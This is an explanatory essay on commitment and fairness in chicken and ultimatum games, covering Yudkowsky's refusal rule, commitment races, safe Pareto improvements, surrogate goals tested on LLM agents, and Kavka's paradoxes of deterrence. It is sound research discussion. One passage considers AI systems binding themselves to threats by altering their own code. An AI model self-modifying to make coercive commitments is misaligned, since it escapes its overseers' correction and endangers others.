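Rules harsher than Yudkowsky's would also deter unfair offers, but they waste more money because the responder refuses more often than she needs to in order to remove the proposer's gain. Suppose she accepted with a probability equal to the share she was offered. She would accept $4 only 40% of the time, so the proposer would expect $2.40 and she would expect $1.60.

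The rule works only for final offers. Suppose the proposer demands $9 and, if the responder refuses, asks for only $5. His expected payoff is 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22. To prevent this, she has to refuse all the early offers and apply the rule only to the last one. This is less of a problem in chicken, because a driver who has thrown away his steering wheel can't make a better offer.

### The rule in chicken

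Mikhail Samin applied the rule to a version of chicken with different payoffs. A driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve and −100 in a crash. If a fair coin toss decides who goes straight, each driver gets ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair share.

Suppose Ben commits himself to going straight, and Ana swerves with probability *q*. He expects 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 105*q* − 100. This is less than the 2 he would expect from accepting the coin toss if *q* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin has Ana swerve 97% of the time, which gives Ben 1.85 and Ana −3.97.

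With the standard payoffs, the coin toss is worth 0 to Ben and his commitment is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10. Ana must therefore swerve with a probability just under 10/11, so that Ben expects slightly less from committing than from the coin toss. She then gets about −1.82 on average, which is worse than the −1 from always yielding but much better than the −10 from never yielding.

This also gives her a milder fallback. If she goes straight after a breakdown with a probability just over 1/11, a predictor gains nothing by refusing the coin toss:

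| Ana's fallback | Predictor | Stubborn opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Go straight just over one time in eleven | 0 | −1.82 |
| Go straight every time | 0 | −10 |

The milder fallback deters the predictor as well as certain crashing does, and a driver who uses it loses less than a fifth as much against a stubborn opponent. It also makes accidental breakdowns in the talks far less harmful. Two drivers who both use it crash in about one of every 121 breakdowns and lose 0.08 each on average, while two drivers who always go straight after a breakdown lose 10 each.

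In Nash's theory, though, this would be a poor fallback. If Ben's fallback is to go straight, the disagreement point is about −1.82 for Ana and 0 for him, and an equal split of the surplus leaves her with −0.91. To get a fair coin toss, she must also resist each smaller unfair demand just enough to cancel Ben's gain from it.

The margin for error is also thin. If Ben wrongly believes that she goes straight only one time in twelve, he expects to gain 0.08 by threatening her. She could widen the margin by going straight one time in five, so that he would lose 1.2 on average by threatening her, but she would then average −2.8 against a stubborn opponent.

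### Programs that cap the other side's payoff

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* discusses agents who decide in advance how far to let their actions depend on what they learn about others. One commenter illustrated the difficulty of this decision with HawkBot, a program that always goes straight. If an agent swerves against HawkBot, its opponents have a reason to turn themselves into HawkBots, but if it goes straight, the two crash.

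Another commenter described a program that avoids both results when the players can read each other's code:

1. It tries to agree with the other program on a joint plan, such as a fair coin toss. This works only if the two programs have compatible ideas of the best plan.
2. If they can't agree, it calculates what the other program would have got under the plan that it considers best, and subtracts a small penalty. The result is a cap.
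3. It then gets as much as it can for itself while keeping the other program's expected payoff at or below the cap.

Suppose Ana's program considers the fair coin toss best and sets the penalty at 0.1. It then swerves 90% of the time against HawkBot, so HawkBot gets −0.1 and her program gets −1.9. Ben would have done better with a program that accepted the coin toss, so the penalty gives him a reason to write one. The commenter reasoned that choosing a decision theory is itself a move in the game.

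Programs can show each other the probabilities they use, but this is harder for people. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of trying the idea in a pay review. The employee told their boss that they would certainly stay after a top rating, stay with 90% probability after an average one, and stay with 50% probability if put on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die to decide, and stayed.

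The boss didn't see the roll, and had thought it unnecessary to use a random number that both could check. A single case like this can't show whether the probabilities influenced the rating. Ben would have a similar problem on the road, because a driver who resists one time in eleven usually looks the same as one who always yields.

### When the drivers disagree about what is fair

Ben may make an unfair demand because he believes it is fair. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that this can happen even when both sides know all the payoffs, since one may favour Nash's bargaining rule and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky.

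Suppose each driver thinks they deserve to win 60% of coin tosses. Ben's final offer is a weighted coin that lets him go straight 60% of the time. If Ana refuses it, he will go straight. The coin is worth +0.2 to him and −0.2 to her. She thinks he deserves to win only 40% of the time, which would be worth −0.2 to him.

If Ana refuses with probability *r* and goes straight, Ben expects 0.2(1 − *r*) − 10*r*. To bring this below −0.2, she must refuse slightly more than 3.9% of the time, and every refusal causes a crash. At that rate, Ben averages about −0.2 and Ana about −0.58. Both would have done better without bargaining, since the mixed equilibrium gives them −0.1 each.

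The cost depends on how far apart their claims are:

| Share of tosses each claims | Refusals, each a crash | Ben's average | Ana's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4% | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 55% | 2.0% | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 3.9% | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| 75% | 9.5% | −0.50 | −1.40 |

Making the crash more destructive hardly changes these averages, because refusals become rarer. If a crash cost each driver 1,000 and both claimed 60%, Ana would refuse about once in 2,500 offers and average −0.60.

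This can happen even if neither driver is greedy. Suppose Ana loses 10 in a crash and Ben loses 9.5. Under the coco value, Ben should win five tosses in eight, while under the ROSE value each driver should win half. If Ben demands the coco split and Ana believes the ROSE split is fair, she must refuse about 2.6% of the time to make his demand unprofitable.

Two payoff-capping programs would handle the 60% dispute somewhat better. Leaving aside the penalty, each caps the other's payoff at −0.2. Both can meet their caps if each goes straight about 14% of the time. They then crash 2% of the time and get −0.2 each, which is still worse than their payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

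Yudkowsky's original proposal, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. It did not use random refusals. Each side lists the bargains it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later bargain is worse for both sides, but especially for the side making the list, as in (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet somewhere.

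In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. In the 60% dispute, that would again give each of them −0.2. But Ben's payoff would then depend only on Ana's idea of fairness, so he could exaggerate his own claim without lowering his payoff.

Yudkowsky replied that if even a few people accept unfair terms, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, and two people who exaggerate waste a great deal when they meet. The other side must therefore lose at least a little for each step away from the fair bargain.

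DiGiovanni raises a different problem in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, which is that Ben might refuse to take part in Yudkowsky's procedure. If he expects Ana to back down without it, he may worry that she will demand more once she knows that the procedure will prevent a costly conflict. She could promise not to, but he would have to verify what she would have demanded if he had refused.

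Agents could also revise their ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports experiments in which such agents reached agreement more often than rigid agents but were easier to exploit.

Players could also make failed bargains less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can renegotiate when they would otherwise fail to coordinate. It proves that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation.

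Combining this with Yudkowsky's rule would take care, because the rule works only if Ana's refusals hurt Ben. If the drivers renegotiated every crash into mutual swerving, demanding 60% could never leave him with less than 0, however often she refused. To keep the deterrent, the renegotiated outcome would have to spare Ana the damage of a crash while leaving Ben about as badly off as if they had crashed.

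### Opponents who are not deterred

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who replies that he has already locked in a low offer. The responder's probabilities of refusing can no longer influence him, so refusing only costs her money. Similarly, when Ana resists a stubborn driver, she loses 0.82 more on average than if she had swerved.

The reply is that Ana's policy is meant for drivers who haven't yet decided whether to commit. Suppose a share *s* of drivers are stubborn and the rest are predictors. Ana averages −1.82*s* by resisting just enough and −1 by always swerving, so resisting is better if fewer than 55% of drivers are stubborn. Going straight after every breakdown is better than always swerving only if fewer than 10% are stubborn.

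This calculation assumes that a crash is equally bad for both drivers. The rule offers little protection to a driver who has much more to lose than the other. If a crash is worth −100 to Ana and only −2 to Ben, she must go straight more than one time in three to make his threat unprofitable. Against a stubborn opponent, her average payoff would then be about −34, so resisting would be better than swerving only if fewer than about 3% of drivers were stubborn.

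She also has to know how much Ben would lose. Samin advises never giving in to a threat if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, but if she follows that advice, she again faces the losses from crashing every time.

Some obstacles aren't threats. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, since resisting it would not prevent future boulders. *Ultimatum Game* distinguishes such natural features of the world from machines that someone has designed. A farmer shouldn't refuse an "unfair" harvest from a field, but a proposer facing a robot built to reject anything below $9 should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time.

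This gives people a reason to disguise their threats as boulders, for instance by sending an employee who has no authority to negotiate. Ana can respond by treating whoever sent the employee as her real opponent, but this works only if she can tell that someone sent him. Otherwise, she has to estimate how many of the boulders she meets are natural.

Her policy may also fail to deter Ben if he can't tell her apart from people who give in more easily, whom *Ultimatum Game* calls doves. Suppose half of all drivers are doves who always swerve. Ben gains 1 from each of them, so the other half must go straight more than two times in eleven to make his threat unprofitable on average. At about that rate, each driver in the other half gets an average of about −2.64 when he threatens them. If more than ten drivers in eleven are doves, the rest can't deter him even by going straight every time.

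The article suggests that doves may help explain why people refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In one experiment, people accepted $3 out of $10 only 45% of the time, while under the rule they would accept it about 71% of the time.

### A rule without a derivation

Yudkowsky suggests that the rule may follow from logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and updateless decision theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* also suggests that someone who refuses a $4 offer with 17% probability may be gaining a reputation for systematic rationality, not useful irrationality. But *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the rule from a plausible decision theory.

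The gap matters because the same theory can also recommend exploitation. According to the article, an updateless responder facing a CDT proposer would reject anything below $9, so the proposer, foreseeing this, would offer $9. Ana can likewise get +1 against a predictor by always going straight. Being updateless therefore doesn't by itself lead an agent to settle for a fair share. The rule adds an idea of fairness, which has to come from outside the theory.

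Defenders of the rule argue that the fair share is a natural point for people to settle on. If everyone follows the rule, nobody gains by claiming more or less than others think they deserve. Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste without giving people a reason to lie about their preferences, and Yudkowsky designed the rule to remove that reason while wasting as little as possible.

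*Cooperative Oracles*, a post from 2017, formalised part of the idea. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is in every fair set and can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. The post proves that such an outcome exists if each player has a response that avoids being exploited, whatever the others do, and those responses meet some further mathematical conditions.

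In one of its examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by cooperating, but each thinks they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves only 0.8. Each also insists that the other get 0.1 less than that for every unit their own payoff falls below 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each.

The method also works in chicken. If each driver feels exploited whenever the other gets more than 0, the best outcome both accept is for both to swerve. The proof shows how players can combine their ideas of fairness, but it assumes the fair sets and so doesn't establish which ideas a rational player should have.

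The rule also assumes that the other side will adapt to it. DiGiovanni objects that Ana has no good reason to be confident of this, since she deliberately avoids adapting her policy to Ben's and he may reason the same way. Theorists therefore still dispute whether the rule would end commitment races. Soto adds that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its beliefs, when to let its actions depend on what it learns about others. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may therefore fail to coordinate, much as two agents with different ideas of fairness do.

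## The view that choosing in advance only moves the contest earlier

Choosing a policy in advance gives Ana an advantage only if Ben has not already done the same. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who understand this will compete to choose first, which he calls a commitment race, and that their haste can cause the crash they all want to avoid.

### How a commitment race works

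Kokotajlo's argument is about agents who judge every choice by its expected consequences alone and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any threat they believe, because by then yielding has the better consequences. For two such drivers, the race goes like this:

1. If Ana learns that Ben has committed himself to going straight, she will swerve. If he learns that she has committed herself, he will swerve.
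2. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done, and wants the other to find out.
3. While Ana is still studying Ben, she may discover a commitment that she would have to give way to. So she has a reason to commit before she thinks about him.
4. Ben has the same reason. If both act on it, each commits in ignorance of the other, and they crash.

"First" here refers to the order of reasoning, not the order in time. The predictor moved before Ana, but he came second in this sense because his move depended on her policy. Ana can also stop being first without hearing anything about Ben. If she concludes that a driver in his position would probably commit, that alone gives her a reason to swerve, and he may foresee her conclusion.

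Suppose each driver must either commit blindly or look first. If both look, they toss a fair coin and average 0. If only one looks, that driver sees the other's commitment and swerves. If neither looks, they crash. The payoffs are the same as in chicken, so Ana does better by committing blindly if she thinks the chance that Ben will do so is below 1/10. If both drivers put this chance at 5%, both commit, and each gets −10. They could have checked their estimates only by looking, which would have meant giving up the advantage of committing blindly.

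Drivers would collectively gain by thinking longer before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may make commitments they have hardly thought about. Kokotajlo recalls that he resolved to be updateless as soon as he learned of the idea, and that he was later glad he had no way to bind himself. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

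Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, which suggests the race is avoidable. Kokotajlo answers that people care about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves. An AI system might bind itself by altering its own code, prove to others that it had done so, and have less to fear from retaliation.

### What an agent gains and loses by learning

Soto attributes the race to a trade-off. If Ana lets her move depend on what she learns about Ben, she can respond well to whatever he does and never has to crash. But Ben can then use what she learns to control her move, as the predictor did. If she ignores what he does, he can't control her move, but she will crash into him if he has already committed.

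The trade-off also arises outside chicken. Soto imagines a bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. In one version, Ana is asked to pay $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, she receives $1,000, but only if she would have paid had it been odd. Before she knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. If she calculates the digit first, finds that it is odd and acts on what she knows, she will refuse to pay. She therefore has a reason not to calculate it, although the answer might be useful to her elsewhere.

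Soto argues that Ben's opponent only moves the problem if she learns everything and decides afterwards which facts to use. If what she learns affects how she makes that decision, Ben can steer it. Otherwise, she has gained nothing from learning.

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because she responds to each discovery as her earlier self would have wanted. Ana could calculate the digit and still pay the $100. This is a good answer to the bet, where the odds are known. But in chicken, what her earlier self would have wanted depends on what she then believed about other drivers. If she started out nearly certain that they were predictors, she will go straight at all of them, including the stubborn ones.

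This is why Soto thinks no single rule suits every agent. An agent does best to ignore other drivers' moves if it expects mostly predictors, and to respond to them if it expects mostly stubborn drivers. It is also unclear which kind of agent would survive longer. Soto compares agents who stake everything on their first beliefs to gamblers who bet too much of their wealth and are eventually ruined. Agents who always respond avoid ruin, but they may gradually lose most of what they have to exploiters.

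### Why intelligence may not be enough

DiGiovanni thinks that expecting more capable agents to find a way out, as they would with many other failures to cooperate, confuses two kinds of problem. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on an outcome they would all prefer and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which outcome to aim for.

The prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem. Two programs that can read each other's code can solve it by following the rule "cooperate if your code is the same as mine, and otherwise defect". Even CDT agents would have reason to submit such programs. Chicken, by contrast, is a bargaining problem. Both drivers want to avoid the crash, but Ana's best outcome is Ben's worst apart from the crash.

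DiGiovanni and colleagues show that letting programs read each other's code doesn't remove this difficulty. In their example, two people send programs to arrange a meeting, and each person prefers a different time. A flexible program insists on its owner's time unless the other program insists unconditionally, in which case it accepts the other time. If each person expects the other to send a flexible program, each does best to send one that insists unconditionally. No meeting then takes place, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because their owners wrote them before either program could read the other.

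The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent meets, so there is no single best method for all capable agents to discover. Agents that have learned from different opponents may bargain differently even if they follow the same decision theory.

DiGiovanni also distinguishes commitments made by mistake from those made deliberately. If Ana commits to a harsh demand because she never thought of a fair compromise, more thought can correct the mistake. But if she ignores Ben's demands so that he can't influence her, more thought won't remove her reason for ignoring them.

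### Discovering stubborn drivers too late

Even correcting an error can have a price. The open-minded agent studied by Macé and colleagues, who had never thought of stubborn drivers, reconsiders her policy when they first occur to her. Her complete policy has to cover three situations:

- She sees the other driver swerve.
- She sees him go straight, and it still hasn't occurred to her that he may be stubborn.
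- She sees him go straight, and it does occur to her.

Suppose Ana goes straight in the first two situations. The table gives her standard payoffs for three ways of handling the third:

| Once she thinks of stubborn drivers, Ana | Ordinary predictor | Stubborn driver | Average if half are stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | +1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Goes straight just over two times in eleven | +1 | −2.64 | −0.82 |

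If Ana must choose between always going straight and always swerving, swerving looks right in hindsight. Going straight had seemed best only because she hadn't considered the drivers who would crash into her. If she had considered them at the outset and believed they made up more than two in eleven drivers, she would have planned to swerve. But an ordinary predictor who knows that she will reconsider can exploit her by going straight.

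Macé and colleagues define two virtues that an agent might want. One is to follow the policy she should have chosen at the start, judged by everything that has now occurred to her. The other is never to lose out because an opponent made her aware of something. If half of all drivers are stubborn, swerving has only the first virtue and going straight has only the second. If only 2% are stubborn, going straight has both. They conclude that no way of being updateless guarantees both in every case.

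Their example leaves out policies that involve chance, which reduce the conflict. A predictor gains by going straight at Ana only if she swerves more than nine times in eleven, so he swerves if she goes straight slightly more often than two times in eleven. She also loses far less to stubborn drivers than if she always went straight. When half of all drivers are stubborn, this policy deters predictors and does better than always swerving. Once more than 55% are stubborn, she does better by always swerving, and predictors can exploit her again.

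Kokotajlo doubts that open-mindedness ends the race, because drivers can now compete by behaving in ways Ana hasn't imagined, so that she revises her beliefs and gives way. Defenders reply that she ends up no worse off than if she had known about such drivers from the beginning, and that others can gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo finds this little comfort, because a person who gives in to blackmail might also have planned to give in had he known it was coming, and the blackmailer still exploits him.

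Macé and colleagues also accept that an open-minded agent might choose to close her mind for good. She might do so if other drivers could predict a fixed policy more easily, since they would then be more likely to give way. That would bring back the incentive to commit early.

### Would rational agents race at all?

Yudkowsky argued, in reply to Kokotajlo, that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Someone who refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable gives the other side no reason to commit early. He was also suspicious of any theory in which whoever commits first takes almost everything, especially if the agent that thinks less beats the one that thinks more. The same suspicion about the claim that two perfectly rational beings must both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma had led him to develop timeless decision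 theory, a forerunner of FDT, under which they can cooperate.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less confident that a solution exists. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and thought everyone who tried it had become stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general theory, even an informal one. Dai thought agents might do no better than to commit as cleverly and quickly as they can, perhaps with some trading along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he could not solve, and said he had been describing what a solution should look like without claiming to have derived one.

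DiGiovanni objected that Ben may refuse to adapt, just as Ana does. Kokotajlo replied that nobody can exploit an agent who never gives in, because exploitation means that the exploiter gains. DiGiovanni accepted this but pointed out that the two will still crash. This can happen even if Ben is sensible, because he may have made a commitment that looked worthwhile before he knew anything about Ana.

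Kokotajlo expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races better than people do. He is less sure that the AI systems people build will be rational in this sense, because the standard theories their designers might use lead to such races. He thinks agents can defend themselves by learning from the norms that human societies have developed against bullying, and by putting off thinking about particular opponents until they understand commitment races in general. He also thinks bullying becomes less worthwhile as more agents refuse to give in to it. Dai replied that people are bad at resisting threats, that governments often negotiate with terrorists, and that AI systems that learn from people may turn out no better.

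The standard payoffs support Kokotajlo's last point. Once more than one driver in ten commits blindly, looking first is the better choice. If drivers always knew the true share of blind committers, that share would settle at about one in ten, and only one meeting in a hundred would end in a crash. So the race need not be disastrous among well-informed drivers, but it rewards those who commit before they are well informed.

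### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the contest as it is but makes its worst outcome less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that makes no player worse off, no matter how the original game would have gone.

Suppose Ana and Ben each hire a driver and pay a bonus based on the standard payoffs. They then agree to use padded cars, so that a crash costs each of them 2 instead of 10. The bonuses stay the same:

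| Outcome | Owners' original payoffs | Owners' payoffs with padded cars | Payoffs used for the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One goes straight | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

The hired drivers have the same incentives as before, so they should make the same moves. If both would have gone straight, each owner now gets −2 instead of −10. If they would have played the mixed equilibrium, each owner's average rises from −0.1 to −0.02. If Ana's driver would have won, Ana still wins. The owners can accept the change without agreeing on which of these would have happened.

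The bonuses have to stay the same because drivers with less to lose in a crash would take more risks. If the bonuses also counted a crash as −2, each driver in the mixed equilibrium would go straight half the time instead of one time in ten. They would crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each owner would average −0.5. The owners would be worse off with padded cars than with ordinary ones.

The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a representative decide whether to send an army, and if both send one, a devastating war follows. The countries can do better by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. Each gives this instruction only if the other does too, because otherwise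 a country that kept its army could take the desert.

This assumes that the representatives never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who has to choose which game the two will play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally and uses it for commitments that others can verify only after the event. That assumption is plausible if the representatives care only about their bonuses, but less so if they know that a crash is now nearly harmless and let that affect how they play.

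### When nobody has padded cars

The padded cars add an outcome that the original game doesn't have. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that most earlier methods don't work in games like plain chicken, where neither move is always worse than the other. Payments between the drivers don't help with the standard payoffs either, because the payoffs already add up to 0, the highest possible total, in every outcome except a crash.

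Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside bettor. With the standard payoffs, their scheme would work as follows:

1. Ana and Ben agree that they will both swerve on the road, whatever happens next.
2. They sell an outsider a contract that pays 20 if both of them choose "straight" in the next step, and otherwise pays nothing.
3. Each secretly writes down "straight" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices together.
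4. If only one of them wrote "straight", the other pays that person 1. If both did, each pays 10 to the holder of the contract.

Each choice leads to the same gains and losses as it would have on the road, so Ana and Ben should choose as they would have there. An outsider who assumes the mixed equilibrium expects both to write "straight" one time in a hundred, so will pay up to 0.2 for the contract. Nobody crashes, and if Ana and Ben split the 0.2 equally, each averages 0 instead of −0.1.

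In this scheme, the reverse of insurance, the drivers receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out when things go badly. It works only if the sale doesn't affect their choices. They must not commit to a choice before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a crash on paper more likely. They must not learn the price until they have chosen, because they could infer from it what the bettor expected.

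Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Allowing payments between the players made these improvements substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. It also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because the players could use payments to shift the gains between them.

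### Why each side might accept

Ana and Ben can both accept the arrangement because it leaves her threat as strong as before. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that one side can adopt alone. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but carrying out that threat would not harm Bob. Alice and Bob don't have to estimate who would have won.

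Researchers used 101 scenarios to test four ways of getting a language model to respond to a new kind of threat as it would to an ordinary one. The two best methods were fine-tuning the model and having it translate the new threat into an ordinary one, then respond to the translated version in a separate context. Both made its responses to the two kinds of threat match much more closely than simple instructions did, and the translation method had the fewest side effects. A model can therefore treat the two threats alike, but the tests didn't establish that a real opponent would trust it to do so and change which threat it makes.

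An agreement also requires both sides to want it. The renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues first work out what would have happened without renegotiation. If that outcome is a crash and both programs accept the same replacement, they use the replacement. Otherwise, the original outcome stands. A program's owner therefore loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, as long as the other side doesn't bargain harder because of it.

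The main result is that, under such assumptions, no player has to end up with less than their worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In chicken this is −1, the payoff from swerving alone. The drivers could replace the crash with a lottery in which they crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve, which is worth −1 to each. If Ana accepts this lottery, Ben has no new reason to refuse to yield, because he gets −1 whether he yields or holds out for the lottery. If she accepted mutual swerving instead, he would get 0 by holding out, so he might no longer yield and she might lose a chance to win. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the drivers will avoid all of the damage.

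### What remains undecided

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't decide who wins. The drivers may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since Ana and Ben would each like to replace every crash with their own win. The guarantee of −1 only partly solves this problem.

A further difficulty is that agents may demand more because they expect a failure to harm them less. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the safety measure. Under the second, it also makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that no safety measure would apply. Researchers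 have not settled which condition the other side should insist on.

DiGiovanni also says the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking, because it offers the replacement outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proof assumes the players commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. It is less clear what happens if one side commits first and the other sees that commitment.

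Timing therefore still matters. An agent that hastily commits to carrying out every threat may be unable to accept a safer substitute later. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the demands come first, the agent setting them may be one that will not suffer from the threats and so has less reason to keep the demands moderate. If Ben has thrown away his steering wheel without agreeing to anything, Ana still loses 10 in a crash.

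## Is it rational to go straight once bargaining has failed?

Suppose Ana expected fewer than one negotiation in ten to fail, so she adopted the policy of going straight if talks failed. The talks have now failed, and she can see that Ben won't swerve. She will get −1 if she swerves and −10 if she keeps to her policy. She adopted the policy to improve Ben's offer, but he will make no more offers. A crash might still be worthwhile if other drivers heard about it and gave way to her later, so suppose nobody will hear about it.

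Philosophers debated this choice from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly with nuclear weapons in place of cars.

### The paradoxes of deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race. Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions:

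- It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong.
- A rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, although a vengeful one can.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to try to corrupt herself.

An intention usually matters only because it leads to an act, so people judge the two alike. A deterrent intention also influences other people, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. This is why Kavka thinks forming the intention can be right. But a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself. The nation has strong reasons to want the intention, but it knows that if deterrence failed, it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and vowing to retaliate would not change that.

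The defender would have to change its values instead, perhaps through a programme of re-education. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Strategists had already suggested handing control of the weapons to a machine or to someone eager for revenge, and Kavka added that the defender could hand control to its own future self, whose values would have changed.

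Ana can throw away her steering wheel, hire a reckless driver, or teach herself to hate backing down more than crashing. But if she keeps her wheel and her present preferences, she knows before the talks begin that she will have conclusive reason to swerve if they fail.

Kavka later removed the opponent from the problem. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, the money will reach your account in the morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon, drinking can only make you ill. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, you can hardly intend to, so you won't get the million.

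### Does a rational plan make the act rational?

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliating could be rational after all. Duncan MacIntosh sets out the reasoning in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991). In outline, it is:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate has the best expected result, so forming it is rational.
2. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational too.

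Gauthier contrasted an agent who always chooses the best available act with one who chooses the best disposition, meaning a settled tendency to act in a certain way, and then acts on it. Only the second can make a believable threat to retaliate, so the second does better. In Gauthier's view, retaliating is rational because the disposition to retaliate is rational.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej reasoned from the act back to the intention. He argued that retaliating after an attack is irrational and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the intention to retaliate was irrational from the start. He also applied Gauthier's own standard at a later time. Before the talks, a disposition to go straight is better for Ana if talks rarely fail. After a breakdown, that disposition is worth −10 to her and a disposition to swerve is worth −1, so the disposition to swerve is now better.

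Gauthier answered that the agent had already allowed for the possibility of failure when she chose her disposition, so reconsidering would count that possibility twice. MacIntosh rejects this because Ana can no longer influence Ben, as she might have when she chose her disposition.

The philosopher David Lewis accepted the paradox as true. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. In his words, it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it required. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because judging the policy is different from judging the acts. He admitted that forming the intention, which the agent should do, may cause her to retaliate, which she should not do.

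Lewis also considered an objection on Gauthier's behalf, that Ana might have to give herself a desire to go straight in order to really intend it, and going straight would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that if the new desire conflicted with the rest of her desires, acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense. Parfit (2001) likewise holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

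Gauthier's argument establishes that Ana can't sincerely threaten to go straight while planning to swerve, but not that crashing is better than swerving once the threat has failed. That conclusion also requires the principle that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, which Lewis and Parfit deny.

MacIntosh tries to reach Gauthier's conclusion without this principle. He argues that if Ana would do better with different preferences, rationality requires her to acquire them. Once she would rather crash than back down, going straight is her best act. This works only if her preferences really change before the talks. If she still prefers backing down to crashing, his argument gives her no reason to crash.

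### Gauthier's retreat

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats, but still held that a rational agent keeps useful promises. His example, adapted from David Hume, is about a farmer whose crops ripen a week before her neighbour's. She wants his help with the harvest and offers to help with his in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she would lose nothing by breaking her word. But her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if she means to help him.

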